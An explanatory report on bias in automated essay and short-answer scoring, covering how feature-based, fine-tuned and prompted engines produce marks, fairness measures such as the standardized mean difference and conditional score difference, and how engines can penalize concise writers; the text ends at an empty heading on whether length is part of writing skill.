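# Bias in automated essay and short-answer scoring: demographic groups, individual writing styles and concise writers

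## How automated scoring works and what counts as bias in it

Automated scoring uses software to mark written responses, from one-sentence answers on a biology test to full essays. Ellis Page proposed grading essays by computer in 1966, and testing programs now score millions of responses a year this way. Most scoring engines (here, any software that marks written responses) imitate human raters. Trained raters mark a sample of responses, and developers use those marks to build a system that predicts what raters would give new responses. Testing programs use these engines mainly to save money and time. The Texas Education Agency, which runs that state's exams, estimated that scoring essays by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*).

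Any such engine will sometimes give a mark that differs from a careful rater's. Random errors tend to cancel out over many responses. Bias is error that consistently raises or lowers some students' marks but not those of other students with comparable skill.

### From a student's answer to a mark

Texas has documented the automated scoring engine for its State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) in enough detail to trace how an essay is scored. Before students take the exam, educators choose "anchor" responses from a field test, agree on the score each one deserves, and use them to train human scorers, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). Developers then train the engine on field-test responses and the scores people gave them. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that this sample contained 3,000 responses, which went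 through two rounds of human scoring.

Suppose a seventh grader submits an essay. The rubric offers up to three points for ideas and two for language conventions. The reported score is the sum of two raters' points, so the ideas score runs from 0 to 6. The remaining scoring steps in this example come from the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on that year's reading and writing exams.

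Simple rules apply first. An essay gets a zero if it has eight words or fewer, or if it copies 80 percent of its text from the reading passage or the instructions. Human scorers do not review these zeros. In spring 2024, the word-count rule gave zeros to 9.6 percent of third-grade essays.

Essays that pass become numbers. The engine computes measures of syntax, grammar, spelling, text complexity, paragraphing and sentence variety, along with others that track the meaning of the response. Two statistical models turn these numbers into probabilities, one fitted to the first human rater's marks and one to the second's. The chance of a combined ideas score of 2, for instance, is

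P(2) = P₁(0)·P₂(2) + P₁(1)·P₂(1) + P₁(2)·P₂(0)

where P₁(0) is the first model's probability for a mark of 0, P₂(2) the second model's probability for a mark of 2, and so on. The engine outputs whichever total has the highest probability. That output is a forecast of what two people would have given the essay. Nothing in the calculation measures good writing independently of their marks.

Another model then estimates how likely the mark is to match a human score. A person scores the essays in the lowest tenth on this estimate, essays full of words absent from the training sample (The Texas Tribune gave the example of heavy slang), and a random tenth of all responses, which the agency uses to monitor the engine. The human scorer doesn't see the engine's mark, and only the human mark counts.

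Partway through the spring 2024 testing window, the contractor Cambium Assessment refitted the models to that season's human-scored answers and rescored everything. The engine alone determined the final scores of about 72 percent of 9.69 million responses. Menchaca reported that Texas was still using the engine in October 2026, with people reviewing a quarter of the scores. A parent or district that doubts a score can request a human rescore for a fee, which the state waives if the score changes.

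### Three kinds of engine

Engines differ most in the middle of this path, where text turns into a mark.

In a feature-based engine, people decide in advance what to measure, and a statistical formula weighs the measurements. Page's Project Essay Grade worked this way in the late 1960s, and the Texas engine is closest to this kind, according to its documentation. The standard example is e-rater, from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organization behind the TOEFL English test. According to ETS's *e-rater® Scoring Engine*, developers derive a weight for each feature from human-scored essays and apply the same formula to every new essay. ETS acknowledges that e-rater "doesn't have the ability to read". It runs inside Criterion, a classroom feedback service, and ETS has also paired it with human raters on the GRE, a graduate admissions test. This design makes it easier to check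 for bias because an auditor with access to the formula can look up what each feature contributes.

To make a fine-tuned scoring model, developers start with a pretrained language model such as BERT, a neural network already trained on large amounts of general text, and adjust its internal parameters until it reproduces human marks. *S-GRADES* (2026), a benchmark that pools fourteen scoring datasets, traces strong essay-scoring results with such models to work from 2019 and 2021. Ch'ng and Chua (2026), in *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, use a typical method. Their model, a compressed version of BERT, processes an essay in overlapping chunks of at most 512 word pieces, averages the results into one long list of numbers, and converts that list into a mark. Nobody chose what the numbers represent, so brevity or dialect can affect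 the mark without any developer intending it. The same approach works for short answers. Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, fine-tuned a Hebrew BERT-type model on 669 students' answers to two biology questions, with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of ten rubric points on each question.

Fine-tuned models are easy to find in research papers, but their commercial use is harder to confirm. ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* describes the engine for the 2026 TOEFL writing section as proprietary AI trained on human ratings, which could mean either a feature-based engine or a fine-tuned one. According to *2026 TOEFL iBT*, a Sabancı University briefing on the new test, ETS staff have said that some responses may not get human review.

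Prompted models are the newest kind of automated scorer, with studies of GPT-4 as a marker dating from 2023. The user gives a general chat model written instructions and the student's response. In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a rubric, one sample essay for each score from 1 to 6, and the percentage of essays that had earned each score, to try to mimic what a teacher might do. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues used narrower prompts. Each prompt told the model to act as a biology assessment expert, described one rubric point, included two to ten scored examples, and asked for a 1 if the answer contained that point and a 0 if it did not.

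This method suits classrooms because it needs no training data and little expertise. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) tests models small enough for a school to run on a consumer graphics card. State programs are more cautious, and Texas officials stress that their engine is not generative AI like ChatGPT. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) points out that chat models typically provide no calibrated measure of confidence. Without one, a program cannot pick out doubtful scores for human review the way Texas does.

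### What a mark ought to depend on

To judge whether a mark is biased, we need to know what it should depend on, which educational measurement calls the construct. *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring* (Madnani, Loukina and colleagues, 2017) uses the term for the knowledge and skills a test is meant to measure, such as reading comprehension or logical reasoning. The paper defines a test as fair when differences in scores are due only to differences in those skills. It calls anything else that consistently shifts marks, such as the test-taker's gender, a construct-irrelevant factor.

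Which factors are irrelevant depends on the test. Madnani and colleagues note that people whose first language uses the Roman alphabet have an advantage on an English test, and that this is acceptable because the test measures command of written English. Correct spelling earns points on a Texas essay, where conventions are part of the rubric, but a student who misspells "haemoglobin" in a biology answer may still understand respiration.

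Length is a difficult case because better writers tend to write more. Madnani and colleagues accept that fluency, which goes with length, is part of writing skill, but they insist that a longer essay should not automatically score higher. An engine can match human marks closely by relying on length, and its overall accuracy will not reveal this unless someone checks how much of that accuracy length accounts for.

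Scoring is only one source of unfairness in testing. Madnani and colleagues also list test design, administration and the interpretation of scores; on some tests, even screen resolution affects results. If a question favours students who happen to know the topic, flawless scoring won't remove that advantage.

### Why a gap in averages does not settle the matter

Groups of students often differ in their average marks, but that alone is weak evidence of bias. Schools, money and time to study are unequally distributed, so we would expect some gaps even from a perfect marker. Madnani and colleagues' rule is to investigate the cause of any gap large enough to matter. Burleigh and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave lower average marks to Black students than to Asian and Pacific Islander students. They noted that human raters had done so too, and that the next step would be to compare students whose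 work was equally good.

Equal average scores across groups are weak evidence that an engine is unbiased. An engine that gives nearly everyone the same mark will shrink the gaps between groups while scoring strong writers in all of them too low. GPT-4o's marks clustered around 3 and 4, and it never gave a 6.

So the comparison has to be between students of comparable skill, but skill can't be observed directly. Auditors usually have human scores instead, and these are inconsistent. Madnani and colleagues cite research showing that marks vary with a rater's fatigue, experience and language background, and the same response can get different marks from different people.

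Using human marks to audit a scoring engine can mislead in two ways. If raters systematically mark down a dialect, an engine that copies them perfectly will show no error, and the audit will miss the bias. Random rater error can also make a fair engine look biased. Suppose raters give the right mark 80 percent of the time, one point too many 10 percent of the time and one point too few 10 percent of the time. Group A has 100 essays that deserve a 5 and 100 that deserve a 4. Group B has 20 that deserve a 5 and 100 that deserve a 4, and neither group has anything better. Among the essays that raters marked 5, about 11 percent of group A's deserve a 4, against 38 percent of group B's. A perfect engine would mark all these essays correctly, averaging 4.89 for group A and 4.62 for group B, so it would appear to under-score group B by about a quarter of a point relative to group A.

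Extra raters reduce this problem, which is one reason high-stakes programs pay for them. They don't help with a prejudice that the raters share.

### Groups of students and individual writers

Most research on biased scoring concerns group-level bias, which means systematically different marks for groups whose skill is comparable. For example, an engine shows this bias if, on essays that all deserve a 4, it gives students from low-income families an average of 3.7 and other students an average of 4.0.

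Gurin Schleifer and colleagues also describe a bias that affects individuals, in which similarly skilled students are treated differently because of a consistent feature of their writing, such as conciseness. One of their biology questions asks why carbon monoxide from cigarettes makes exercise harder. Suppose one student covers seven of the ten rubric points in three short sentences, and another covers the same seven in two paragraphs. A biology teacher would give both a 7. If a scoring engine gives the concise student a 6, and does the same on the next two questions, the student is repeatedly losing points for writing concisely.

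That case is hypothetical, as is the one described by Gurin Schleifer and colleagues, who measured how scoring errors vary with the quality of an answer but did not test concise writers. They cite Madnani and colleagues, who warn that engines may rely too much on length, which is a related but different claim. Direct evidence on brevity is needed to show whether engines penalize concise students of equal skill.

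The distinction still matters in designing an audit, because comparing groups can miss individual-level bias completely. If terse writers are equally common among richer and poorer students, both groups lose the same amount on average and the audit finds no gap. If terse writers are more common in one group, the penalty creates a gap, but the averages don't show its cause. To identify habitually terse writers, an auditor needs several responses from each student, or at least some way of recognizing the habit that doesn't depend on the engine's marks.

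### The essays behind the audits

An audit for group bias needs essays, human scores and information about the writers. For years, researchers used the collection from the 2012 Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP) competition, which has only the essays and scores. To demonstrate a fairness check on it, Madnani and colleagues had to make up a native language for each writer. Much of the public auditing now uses two newer American collections.

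*A large-scale corpus for assessing written argumentation* describes PERSUADE 2.0, a collection of over 25,000 argumentative essays by students in grades 6 to 12. Students answered some of the 15 prompts from their own knowledge and others from source texts. According to Smith (2025) in *Improving Student Writing Through AI*, the team chose the essays from about 600,000 supplied by eight organizations and states. Each essay in PERSUADE 2.0 has an overall quality score. The student records cover gender, race or ethnicity, grade, disability and whether the school classifies the student as an English learner. For part of the collection, they also record economic disadvantage, defined as eligibility for programs such as subsidized school lunches or food assistance. This is a rough proxy for family income because it only splits students into two groups.

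*A large-scale corpus for assessing source-based writing quality* (Crossley, Baffour and colleagues, 2025) describes ASAP 2.0, the successor to the 2012 collection, which adds features the original lacked, including demographic data and a consistent rubric. All its essays respond to source texts, and raters scored each essay from 1 to 6. The version that Ch'ng and Chua used has 24,278 essays and records each student's economic disadvantage, disability, English-learner status, gender, and race or ethnicity.

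Economic status and disability status are each missing for 16.2 percent of the ASAP 2.0 essays. Only 200 essays scored a 6, compared with 9,021 that scored a 3. If those 200 are divided by race or income, some groups will be tiny, so any finding about bias against the highest-scoring writers in a small group deserves suspicion. Because both collections consist of argumentative essays, an engine that passes an audit on them could still score short science answers unfairly.

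## How bias between groups and between individuals is measured

Measures of scoring bias are based on the engine's error on each response, S − H, where S is the engine's score and H is the human rater's score. An error of −1 means that the engine gave one point less than the rater. An auditor has to choose how to average these errors and which students to compare, and these choices can change which group appears disadvantaged.

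### The standardized mean difference

Most audits use the standardized mean difference (SMD). For any group of students,

SMD = (average S − average H) / s

where s is a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Dividing by s makes results comparable across tests with different scales. If raters give English learners an average of 3.0, the engine gives them 2.9, and s is 0.8, the SMD is −0.125.

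Under the usual rule, a group's scores are reviewed if the standardized mean difference (SMD) between machine and human scores exceeds 0.10 in either direction. David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer set this limit in a 2012 framework developed for e-rater. In *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) trace another widely used limit, an SMD of 0.15 for an engine's scores as a whole, to the same framework. Nesbitt and Quesen also give 0.10 as an example of a limit in *Machines Imitating Humans*, a post for the American research organization WestEd, and insist on checking each group separately.

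The 2012 framework also proposed checking, for each group, how closely engine scores follow human scores, how reliable the test scores are, and how well engine scores predict some outside measure. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024), a review of the field, reports that the SMD is typically the only one of the framework's group checks that anyone performs or publishes. Johnson and McCaffrey (2023), in Yaneva and von Davier's *Advancing Natural Language Processing in Educational Assessment*, add that the SMD was the only fairness check required in a competition to score answers from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the main national test of American students.

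Auditors also compute the SMD in different ways. Williamson and his co-authors suggested an s that combines the spread of the human and engine scores, while Johnson and McCaffrey think the human spread alone may suit an engine that replaces raters. A third version rescales both sets of scores to have the same average and spread before subtracting. This removes any overall leniency, which helps if the auditor only cares about differences between groups. But it also stretches the marks of an engine that uses too little of the scale.

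### Three regression measures

*The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019) defines three measures of bias. Each uses a regression, which predicts one quantity from others, and reports R², the share of the variation in that quantity that the regression explains. R² ranges from 0, when a student's group does not help predict the scoring error, to 1, when the group predicts it exactly.

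Overall score accuracy is the R² from predicting the squared error, (S − H)², from group membership. Squaring removes the sign, so scores that are too high and scores that are too low count alike. The measure therefore shows whether the engine makes larger errors for some groups than for others.

Overall score difference is the R² from predicting the plain error, S − H, from group membership. It is similar to the SMD and shows whether the engine scores one group higher than another, relative to human raters.

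Conditional score difference (CSD) holds the human score fixed. The auditor first predicts the error from the human score alone, then from the human score and the group together, and takes the improvement:

CSD = R²(error from H and group) − R²(error from H alone)

This measure comes closest to the definition of group-level bias, which is different marks for students of comparable skill. It uses the human score as a proxy for skill. None of the three measures has a positive or negative sign to show which group benefits, so an auditor who finds a large value has to check the regression's coefficients.

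### A worked example

Suppose an engine scores eight essays, four from each of two groups, and can give half points.

| Student | Group | Human score | Engine score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | 2 | 3.0 | +1.0 |
| A2 | A | 3 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| A3 | A | 3 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| A4 | A | 4 | 4.0 | 0 |
| B1 | B | 3 | 4.0 | +1.0 |
| B2 | B | 4 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| B3 | B | 4 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| B4 | B | 5 | 5.0 | 0 |

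The average error is +0.5 in both groups. The human scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.71, so the SMD is 0.5 / 0.71 = 0.71 for both group A and group B. This is seven times the limit, and an auditor would conclude that the engine over-scores everyone.

The engine's average error is the same in each group, so group membership doesn't help predict the error. The overall score difference is therefore zero, and this measure shows no bias between the groups. Overall score accuracy, which compares squared errors across groups, is also zero because the squared errors match too.

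Among students with the same human score, the engine scores group B half a point higher than group A. Raters gave A2 and B1 a 3 each, but the engine gave A2 a 3.5 and B1 a 4. Raters gave A4 and B2 a 4 each, but the engine gave A4 a 4 and B2 a 4.5. In the regressions, the human score alone accounts for 67 percent of the variation in error, and adding the group raises this to 100 percent, so the CSD is 0.33.

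The overall score difference does not show this because two effects cancel out. The engine scores better essays less generously, which lowers group B's average error, and it favours group B, which raises it. The rescaled SMD shows a difference (−0.24 for group A and +0.24 for group B), so two auditors who both report "the SMD" could disagree about these eight essays.

The CSD is the right measure here for a claim about bias between comparable students. The other measures are for different questions, which may also matter to a program. For example, if a state switches from human raters to this engine, every school's average will rise by half a point, and someone will have to explain the increase.

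### Why an engine may not be able to pass every test

Loukina and colleagues tried their measures on 26,710 recorded answers to a test of spoken English, from 4,452 people with six native languages. The measures don't depend on the answers being spoken. Raters had scored each answer from 1 to 4. The researchers treated these human scores as correct and began with simulated scoring engines whose fairness they knew in advance.

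One nearly perfect scoring model added random noise to each human score and fitted a regression, using no information about native language. Its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.83, but its standardized mean difference (SMD) was −0.13 for German speakers and +0.11 for Japanese speakers, both outside the limit.

The cause was the distribution of scores. German speakers averaged 3.35 and Japanese speakers 2.29, and a noisy engine tends to under-score the best answers and over-score the worst. Johnson and McCaffrey derive the size of the effect. For an engine that predicts scores by linear regression and treats equally skilled people alike, the expected gap for a group is

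average S − average H = −(1 − r²) × (group's average − everyone's average)

where r is the correlation between the engine's scores and the true ones. With r at 0.83 and German speakers about 0.6 points above the overall average of 2.76, the formula gives a drop of just under 0.2 points. Loukina and colleagues report one from 3.35 to 3.16. When they drew a sample of 2,700 answers in which all six groups had the same mix of human scores, this engine's SMDs all fell below 0.02.

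Another simulated engine was blatantly unfair because it ignored the answer and predicted a score from the speaker's native country and the country where they took the test. It still did very well on overall score difference, because predicting scores from country gets each group's average about right. Native language accounted for only 0.2 percent of the variation in its errors, a better result than that of a simulated engine that correlated with human scores at 0.97. The unfairness showed up in its CSD, which was 0.207.

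A low CSD, however, is no evidence that an engine measures anything. An engine that assigned marks at random showed no significant CSD, because random marks don't favour any group at a given skill level. It did badly on overall score difference (0.189), because giving everyone the same expected mark helps weaker groups and hurts stronger ones.

The researchers then trained three versions of a real scoring engine. The baseline used 77 measurements of pronunciation, fluency, grammar and vocabulary. The second version had a separate formula for each native language. The third dropped the 43 measurements that differed most between native-language groups when human scores were the same.

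| Version | Correlation with human scores | Overall score accuracy | Overall score difference | CSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.71 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.062 |
| Separate formula per language | 0.72 | 0.003 | not significant | 0.135 |
| Fewer measurements | 0.67 | 0.004 | 0.045 | 0.030 |

The version with the best overall score difference has the worst CSD, and the version with the best CSD has the worst overall score difference. A developer who tuned an engine to remove gaps in average error between groups could end up with one that uses test-takers' native language to remove them, which Loukina and colleagues compare to holding a thumb on the scale.

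Even the direction of bias depended on the measure. The baseline engine's average error was 0.11 points lower for German speakers than for Spanish speakers, but 0.16 points higher when the comparison was between speakers with the same human score. An auditor who saw only the first figure might have raised German speakers' scores, adding to an advantage they already had.

Loukina and colleagues conclude that total fairness, meaning no difference between groups on any of the three measures, may be unachievable in practice. In their simulations, it occurs when the engine reproduces human scores exactly or when every group has the same distribution of human scores. No engine reproduces human scores exactly, and groups rarely have the same distribution because they differ in schooling and resources. The conclusion rests on one dataset and a handful of models and is not a proof, but the formula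 above gives it general support. For the engines that formula describes, whenever r is below 1 and group averages differ, treating equally skilled people alike produces a gap between groups in average error.

When the measures conflict, which one to prioritize depends on how the test is used. The researchers think that equal accuracy might matter most if several countries use an engine separately and never compare scores, but that a conditional difference would be unacceptable in a high-stakes international exam.

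### Allowing for inconsistent raters

The CSD depends on the human score measuring skill well. Random rater error can make a perfect engine look biased when one group is stronger than the other, as in the earlier example of two groups and an 80-percent-accurate rater.

Johnson and McCaffrey replace the single human score with a "true score", the average mark a response would get from all the raters who might have marked it. In their terms, an engine satisfies separation if, among responses with the same true score, its marks don't depend on the writer's group. This is what the CSD measures, but without the rater noise. An engine satisfies sufficiency if, among responses with the same engine mark, true scores don't depend on group. The two criteria can conflict. The near-perfect simulated engine satisfies separation but fails sufficiency, for the same reason that its SMDs exceed the limit.

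The human score, H, is a noisy measure of the true score, which nobody can observe. In an ordinary regression, this noise weakens the apparent link between human and engine scores, so the estimated group effect includes some of the difference in skill between groups. Johnson and McCaffrey's method, errors-in-variables regression, estimates the noise from a subset of responses marked by two raters and subtracts it from the variation in H before calculating the group effects.

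They tried this on three reading questions, using a deliberately simple scoring engine and about 16,000 to 18,500 answers per question. About 5 percent of the answers had a second rating. A related test found statistically significant unfairness on all three questions. The largest gap between racial groups was about 0.05 points on the first question, which had a 3-point scale, and 0.22 points on the third, which had a 4-point scale. Almost any difference is statistically significant in samples this large, so an auditor also needs to report the size of the difference in points.

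The SMD does not detect rater noise. Neither does quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a standard measure of agreement that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Casabianca and colleagues mention a question on which an engine had an excellent SMD (0.01) and QWK (0.86), but its error was only 25 percent lower than if it had given every response the average true score.

### Checking the engine's ingredients

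The measures so far look only at finished marks. With a feature-based engine, an auditor can also look for the source of a difference, using a check called differential feature functioning. For a feature X, such as grammar errors per hundred words, the auditor takes essays with the same human score h and compares groups:

difference at h = average X for group A − average X for group B

Suppose that among essays that raters marked 4, English learners average five grammar errors per hundred words and other students average three. An engine that deducts points for grammar errors will deduct more from the English learners, even though raters gave the essays the same mark. Whether their final marks are lower depends on the feature's weight and on whether other features compensate. Johnson and McCaffrey therefore multiply the gap between groups on each feature by that feature's weight. Their simple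 engine used pairs of letters as features, and the pairs that most favoured one racial group over another included "tw" and "mo", which would be hard to spot by reading the formula.

ETS distributes RSMTool, an open-source program for these checks that Madnani and colleagues introduced in 2017. It builds a scoring model from features and produces a report on the model's accuracy and fairness. The report plots each feature's average by group at every human score and breaks down the SMD, QWK and other statistics by group. RSMTool can also evaluate scores from other scoring engines. Loukina and colleagues later added code for their three measures.

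RSMTool also tests whether a feature is mostly a stand-in for length. It computes a partial correlation, the correlation between a feature and the human score after removing what both share with length:

partial r = (r_XH − r_XL × r_HL) / √[(1 − r_XL²)(1 − r_HL²)]

Here r_XH is the correlation between the feature and the human score, r_XL between the feature and length, and r_HL between the human score and length. If a vocabulary feature correlates with human scores at 0.6 and with length at 0.8, and length correlates with human scores at 0.7, the partial correlation is only 0.09, so the feature adds little beyond a word count. In Madnani and colleagues' demonstration on the 2012 ASAP essays, every feature contributed something beyond length, though length accounted for a substantial part of some features' correlation with human scores.

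A low partial correlation is a reason to worry that concise writers lose points, but it doesn't show that they do, because it describes features across all essays rather than comparing students of equal skill.

Feature checks have other limits. A gap on one feature may reflect a real difference in that skill, which the group makes up for in other skills. Johnson and McCaffrey show that when auditors hold the engine's score fixed instead of the human score, a biased feature can make an unbiased one look biased, and equal biases in two features can mask each other. In their view, returning to the human score doesn't solve this. The checks also miss unfairness caused by something the engine doesn't measure. If one group is especially good at building an argument and the engine has no feature for argument, that group loses credit, but no feature looks biased. Finally, these checks suit engines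 with a modest number of meaningful features. For a fine-tuned or prompted model, auditors mostly have to work from the final scores.

### Similar people, similar treatment

All of these measures need groups. In 2012, the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a definition of fairness that does without them: similar people should get similar treatment. Formally, for any two people x and y,

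D(S(x), S(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is the difference between their outcomes and d is the distance between the people themselves, on some scale of relevant similarity. If two students are close, their marks must be close.

Doewes, Saxena and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Evaluation for Automated Essay Scoring System*, applied this to 1,569 stories that seventh graders wrote about patience. They turned each story into a list of numbers, measured the distance between each pair of lists, and counted how many of the 1.23 million pairs satisfied the inequality. They did this for four ways of representing text, with three scoring models for each.

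The results depended heavily on how the essays were represented. With simple word counts, at least 99 percent of pairs passed. With LASER, a neural network that represents sentences in many languages, only 52 to 68 percent did, although the engines built on LASER agreed best with human raters. LASER puts most essays close together, so ordinary differences in score break the rule. For this reason, Doewes and colleagues warn against comparing pass rates across representations. The pass rate therefore doesn't clearly show an auditor whether an engine is fair, because it depends as much on the distance scale as on the scores.

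The method is also poorly suited to detecting bias against concise writers. An engine that gave every essay the same mark would pass completely. More importantly, the rule only limits differences in marks between essays that the distance scale counts as similar. Doewes and colleagues judged each distance scale partly by whether the essays it placed close together had similar lengths and word counts, and LASER did best overall on these two features and ten other readable ones. On such a scale, a short essay and a long one that make the same points may count as far apart, and the rule would then permit very different marks. To detect a penalty on brevity, the method would need a distance scale that measures the quality of the content and ignores length, and building one is close to solving the scoring problem itself.

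Doewes and colleagues also depart from Dwork's original definition by comparing essays rather than people. They acknowledge this difference with the example of two students, one with a disability, who write very similar essays. Comparing the texts can't account for the extra effort and time that the student with the disability needed.

### Averaging one student's errors

A more direct approach is to follow the same student across several essays. Suppose the engine's error on each essay is

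error = b + u

where b is the engine's stable bias for or against this student and u is everything that varies from essay to essay, such as the topic, the rater's mood and chance. With one essay, b and u can't be separated. An error of −1 could mean that the engine always takes a point off this student, or that a generous rater happened to mark this essay. Collecting single essays from thousands of students doesn't help, because the spread of errors only reveals the combined size of b and u.

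Averaging over n essays leaves b unchanged and shrinks the typical size of the noise from σ to σ/√n. If σ is 0.6 points, the noise in the average is 0.3 after four essays and 0.2 after nine. Even after nine essays, a student who loses 0.3 points every time would be hard to tell apart from an unlucky one.

Finding out whether such students exist is much easier. With two essays from each of many students, an auditor can check whether errors on the first essay correlate with errors on the second. If stable biases have a standard deviation of 0.3 and σ is 0.6, the expected correlation is 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.6²) = 0.2, which an auditor could clearly detect with a thousand students.

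Loukina and colleagues checked whether an engine's errors in scoring spoken English clustered by speaker and found no clustering, though they mention this only in a footnote. Everyone in the study answered six questions, and no rater scored more than one answer from the same person, so a single harsh rater could not make the engine look biased toward that person. The result is evidence against sizeable individual-level bias in that engine, but it is weak evidence about essays or other engines.

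Finding a stable bias would not show its cause. Engines often under-score the best responses, so a strong student may lose points on every essay for reasons unrelated to style. The auditor should therefore compare the student with others who have similar human scores, as in the CSD, and also needs a separate measure of the suspected habit. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues point out that fairness theory covers any "identifiable and relevant" subgroup, although most research examines only demographic ones. An auditor could define concise writers by the number of words they use per rubric point awarded by human raters, ideally on a different set of answers, and then calculate a CSD for them as for any other group.

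### Small groups

A fixed limit on the SMD doesn't adjust for group size. Suppose an engine has no bias, its errors have a standard deviation of 0.6, and s is 1. In a group of 30 students, chance alone will push the SMD past a limit of 0.10 about 36 percent of the time. In a group of 1,000, it almost never will. Chance can also hide real bias. If the true SMD for the group of 30 is 0.15, the measured SMD will fall within the limit nearly a third of the time.

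The simplest fix is to collect more essays from small groups, and Nesbitt and Quesen recommend oversampling them. Where that isn't possible, the choice of statistical test can depend on group size. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses a conventional test for large groups and a Bayesian test, which gives a range of plausible values, for small ones. As published, the method tests whether groups get the same distribution of outcomes. Scoring researchers reject that standard because groups can differ in skill, so the method would have to be adapted to compare scoring errors before it could be used on a scoring engine.

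*An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025), in the Journal of Educational and Behavioral Statistics, addresses scoring engines directly and reports better results than traditional methods, including robustness to small samples. Empirical Bayesian methods in general use all the groups to estimate how large biases tend to be, and then pull each group's result toward the typical value, most strongly where the data are thin. In the simplest version,

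adjusted bias = observed bias × τ² / (τ² + error²)

where τ is the typical size of real biases across groups and "error" is the uncertainty in this group's result. Take an observed SMD of −0.25 and a τ of 0.05. With the same assumptions as above, the adjusted figure is about −0.04 for a group of 30 and −0.22 for a group of 1,000.

The 2025 test combines this approach with loss functions, which assign a penalty to each kind of mistake. For example, a testing program can treat missing a real bias as three times as bad as a false alarm, then choose the decision with the lower expected loss. The idea comes from research on biased test questions. *Using Loss Functions for DIF Detection* found that such a rule worked better than the standard classification of questions, especially in small samples, given reasonable assumptions about how serious each mistake was.

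If a small group really does face an unusually large bias, pulling its result toward the typical value will make the bias look smaller than it is. Setting a high penalty for missed bias offsets this to some extent, but no method can get as much evidence from a group of 30 as from a group of 1,000.

Small samples also make it harder to tell whether an engine consistently scores a group too low or is just erratic. If an engine scores half of a group's essays one point too high and the other half one point too low, the group's SMD is zero even though every score is wrong. *FairTree* (2026) searches for subgroups with unusual errors, then tests separately for consistent error and for inconsistency. Its simulations, modelled on essay scoring, used comparatively small samples to test whether an audit could be done cheaply.

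### When the human scores are biased

Every measure of error in this section uses the human score as its reference. If the human raters share a prejudice and the engine reproduces it in its scores, the SMD, overall score difference and CSD can all show no bias.

An engine that is fairer than the human raters would do worse in an audit that compares its scores with theirs. Suppose raters take half a point off essays written in a particular dialect, for reasons the rubric doesn't support. If an engine ignored the dialect and gave those essays the marks they deserved, its scores would be half a point above the raters', and the audit would find that it over-scores dialect writers. A developer who adjusted the engine to match the raters would reintroduce their bias. Errors-in-variables regression doesn't solve this problem, because it only corrects for random disagreement between raters.

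Researchers usually assume that the human scores are fair. Loukina and colleagues acknowledge that their human scores might be biased but set the possibility aside. Johnson and McCaffrey also assume fair ratings, but say it is imperative to check the raters before using their methods on a scoring engine.

Checking human raters for bias requires information other than the scores they give. Nesbitt and Quesen describe one attempt, a 2023 study in which Nesbitt and colleagues built an index of African American English features in students' writing to test whether using those features lowered students' scores. The 2012 framework's comparison with an outside measure could also help. If students who write in a dialect do better on the multiple-choice part of a reading test than their essay scores predict, the essay scores, human or automated, may be too low. But multiple-choice questions measure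 somewhat different skills and can have biases of their own, so a mismatch would only be a reason to look more closely at the essays.

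## Response length and the treatment of concise writers

People and scoring engines both usually give longer essays higher marks. That alone doesn't show unfairness, because longer essays are often better. An engine is unfair to concise writers only if it gives them lower marks than wordier students of comparable skill.

### How an engine learns to reward length

Good writers tend to write more, since they have more to say and get it onto the page faster. Human scores therefore rise with length even if raters pay no attention to it. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 between word count and human score in ASAP 2.0, a collection of source-based essays by American students. Given the spread of lengths and scores in that collection, an essay that is 100 words longer scores almost half a point higher on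 average on the 6-point scale.

Training turns this pattern into a weight. Developers choose whatever weights best reproduce the human scores, so anything that helps predict those scores can earn one. Suppose the result is

predicted score = 1 + 0.004 × words + 0.5 × quality

where quality is the engine's combined measure of ideas and language. Two essays both have a quality of 3, but one has 240 words and the other 400. Their predicted scores are 3.46 and 4.10, which round to 3 and 4. The shorter essay ends up a whole point lower, although the engine's own measure of quality is the same for both.

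Rounding exaggerates the difference between these two essays, which is 0.64 points before rounding. Ten more words would have raised the shorter essay's score to a 4. For other pairs, rounding removes the difference completely. These effects roughly cancel over many essays, so a student who habitually writes 160 fewer words than equally good classmates loses about 0.64 points per essay on average.

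Raters don't have to reward length for this to happen. Suppose human scores depend only on quality, the engine's other measurements correlate with quality at 0.8, and length correlates with quality at 0.6. If the measurements and length are related only through quality, they correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. With everything in standard deviations, ordinary regression gives length a weight of

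(0.6 − 0.8 × 0.48) / (1 − 0.48²) = 0.28

Scoring engines give length this weight because it helps predict quality in ways that their other measurements miss. If those measurements captured quality perfectly, the weight would be zero. An engine with crude measures of argument will therefore rely more on length. This improves its overall accuracy but disadvantages students whose essay length is a misleading guide to quality, especially good writers who are brief.

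### Is length part of writing skill?

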